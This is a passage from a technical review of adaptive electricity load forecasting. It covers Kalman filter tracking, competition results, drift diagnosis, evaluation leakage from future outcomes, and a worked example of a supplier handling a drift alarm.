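In 2021, refitting every day instead of every year reduced the error by less than 3%. The filter with a fitted Q reduced it by a further 12%. (The paper's text gives smaller reductions for 2020 and 2021 than its table implies.) With Q = 0, the filter assumes constant coefficients and never discounts old data, and its errors were almost the same as those from daily refitting. Discounting old data therefore mattered more than frequent updating, which fits the finding on Elec2 that fixed-schedule restarts can match a drift detector. The British study did not test daily refitting on recent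 data only, so it probably overstates how much an operator needs a Kalman filter to get this gain.

In seven US cities, the filter's error was 13% lower than that of daily refitting in 2020 and 7% lower in 2021.

In the British data, tracking could also partly replace a missing input. Removing solar and wind capacity from the inputs raised the fixed model's 2019 error by more than 10% but lowered the filter's by 0.4%. Capacity grows slowly, so a changing coefficient can follow it. Tracking would work badly for a missing input that changes overnight, such as whether the day is a public holiday.

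A forecasting competition in early 2021 provided a stricter test, because the organisers released each day's data only after the entrants had submitted their forecasts. Entrants had to predict hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead in an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry and compares its components.

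| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Additive model, never updated | 22.7 MW |
| Additive model, Q fitted to data before 2020 | 15.3 MW |
| Additive model, larger Q based on 2020 data | 12.4 MW |
| Additive model, Viking | 12.7 MW |
| Linear regression, Viking | 11.5 MW |
| Random forest, retrained every day | 15.0 MW |

A value of Q learned in calm years was too small after the pandemic began. Combining many models, with more weight on those that had recently done well, reduced the error to 10.9 MW. The team also kept changing its method by hand during the competition and finished with an error of 10.84 MW, but its original strategy would have given 10.51 MW if left alone. The test covered only 30 days in one place, but it suggests being careful about changing a method because of a few days of results.

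*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) applies Viking to French national load with three sources of weather forecasts. Combining the sources gave a root mean squared error of 961 MW in 2024, compared with 1,000 MW for the best single source. All the models tested were adaptive, so the study does not show how much adaptation improved accuracy. Letting the variance depend on the weather and the calendar improved the filter's own intervals, reducing the loss on the most extreme 1% forecasts by 11 to 14%, although the overall score improved by only about 1%.

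### Is a diagnosis worth having when outcomes are cheap?

In Oda's tests on artificial streams, retraining only after a diagnosed change in the relation between inputs and target was almost as accurate as retraining after every alarm, and it needed 2,000 fewer labels when the drift was a covariate shift.

Retraining once was not always enough. On STAGGER, a single retraining at the known time of the change gave an accuracy of 0.846, but policies that could respond to later alarms reached 0.862.

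Needing fewer labels barely helps with system load, because the operator collects meter readings anyway and 2,000 half-hourly labels are 42 days of readings. It could help a supplier that has to send staff to read meters or pay for a survey of electric-car ownership.

Diagnosing drift can also help a grid operator in ways that Oda's experiment did not measure. It can keep the operator from discarding old records that are still valid, and it can lead the operator to look for a missing input or widen the forecast interval, steps that do not follow from routine retraining. For slow drift in system load, continuous tracking is a sensible default, and diagnosis can be reserved for errors that tracking fails to remove.

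### Updating with outcomes from the future

Online forecasting methods can look better than they are if the evaluation lets them learn from outcomes that have not happened yet. Suppose that every half-hour, a model forecasts the next 48 half-hours. Its midnight forecast covers half-hours 1 to 48, and its 00:30 forecast covers half-hours 2 to 49. A careless evaluation updates the model at 00:30 with all 48 outcomes of the midnight forecast. The model has then trained on 47 of the 48 values it is about to predict. If a factory closes at noon, the model can adapt to the closure more than 11 hours early.

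At 00:30, a real forecaster knows only the first of those 48 outcomes. It has all 48 only for forecasts made at least 24 hours earlier. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists using the wrong forecast horizon as one cause of such leakage, and *Act Now* (2024) finds that existing online forecasting methods update with future values. *Act Now* also finds that removing the leak can make drift harder to handle and that online updates can reduce accuracy. Published gains from online updating are therefore hard to trust unless the study reports when each outcome became available.

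*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) shows that a model that waits for complete outcomes can adapt to a relation that is already out of date. Its method, PROCEED, compares the latest inputs with recent training examples and adjusts the model for the difference. This can work for load because the inputs include recent demand. Act-Now, the method in the earlier paper, updates immediately with the outcomes that have arrived and uses model-generated values for the rest. *Unmix Drift* (2026) extends PROCEED by keeping the differences in each component of the series separate for longer, instead of merging them into one measure of drift.

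Weather data can also leak information from the future. Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of forecasts so that others could reproduce their results. This treats all their models alike, but the errors are probably lower than an operator would get in practice.

Pretrained time-series models learn from large collections of series and can then forecast a new one without further training, but their training data may include the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares versions of one such model, Moirai, trained with and without 0.1% of the evaluation data. For the largest Moirai model, the leak lowered the average percentage error by 34 points. Old public load records are therefore a poor test of whether these models can cope with drift. A fair test would use meter readings from after the model's training ended.

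### One alarm, from detection to action

Suppose a supplier uses DDM to monitor the weather rule from the running example. After 1,000 stable half-hours, insulation halves the chance of high demand on cold days. DDM issues a warning about 265 half-hours later and an alarm after 737, or 15 days.

The supplier checks the data before changing the model. It compares the weather station with a neighbouring one, looks for missing or estimated meter readings, and confirms that nobody has altered the model. It also checks for holidays and other unusual days. In the 2021 competition, de Vilmarest and Goude corrected the recorded load for one unusual Friday before using it to forecast the following Friday.

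Automatic data cleaning can hide drift. *Adaptive electricity consumption forecasting approach for universal environments* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) replaces load readings that are far from the average with the model's own forecasts. At the paper's cutoff, this would replace about 5% of normal readings. After a real change in demand, it could also replace the readings that show the change with forecasts based on the old relationship between demand and its inputs. The supplier should flag such readings for inspection and keep the originals. Zhou and colleagues also ran DDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley on the same load series. The three often disagreed about when drift occurred, so the date of an alarm is only a rough guide to the date of the change.

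The data pass these checks, so the supplier moves on to diagnosis. Cold half-hours are still 20% of the total, so a change in the weather cannot explain the rise in error from 16% to 22%. Demand is still high in 10% of mild half-hours, but in cold ones the share has fallen from 60% to 30%.

This looks like a clear change in the relation, but the 147 recent cold half-hours come from only about three days, and the reference window has only about four cold days. There are 35 ways to choose three days out of seven, so even if high demand was rarer on all three recent days than on any of the earlier four, the p-value could not be lower than 1/35, or 2.9%. The supplier therefore adds 17 cold days from the previous winter, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/2,024. High demand is rarer on all three recent days than on any of the 21 earlier ones.

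The supplier now refits a copy of the rule, using all the mild records but only the recent cold ones. DDM would normally train the new rule only on the 472 half-hours since the warning, discarding hundreds of mild records that are still valid. The supplier runs both rules and holds extra reserves on cold days. Over the next three cold days, the new rule is right about 70% of the time and the old one about 30%, so the supplier switches to the new rule and restarts DDM.

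It then compares districts and finds that demand fell mainly where many houses have new insulation. Once the supplier has records of which districts are insulated, it can add them as an input. This should reduce the error from 14% to 12.4% and make another refit less likely to be needed as the insulation spreads.
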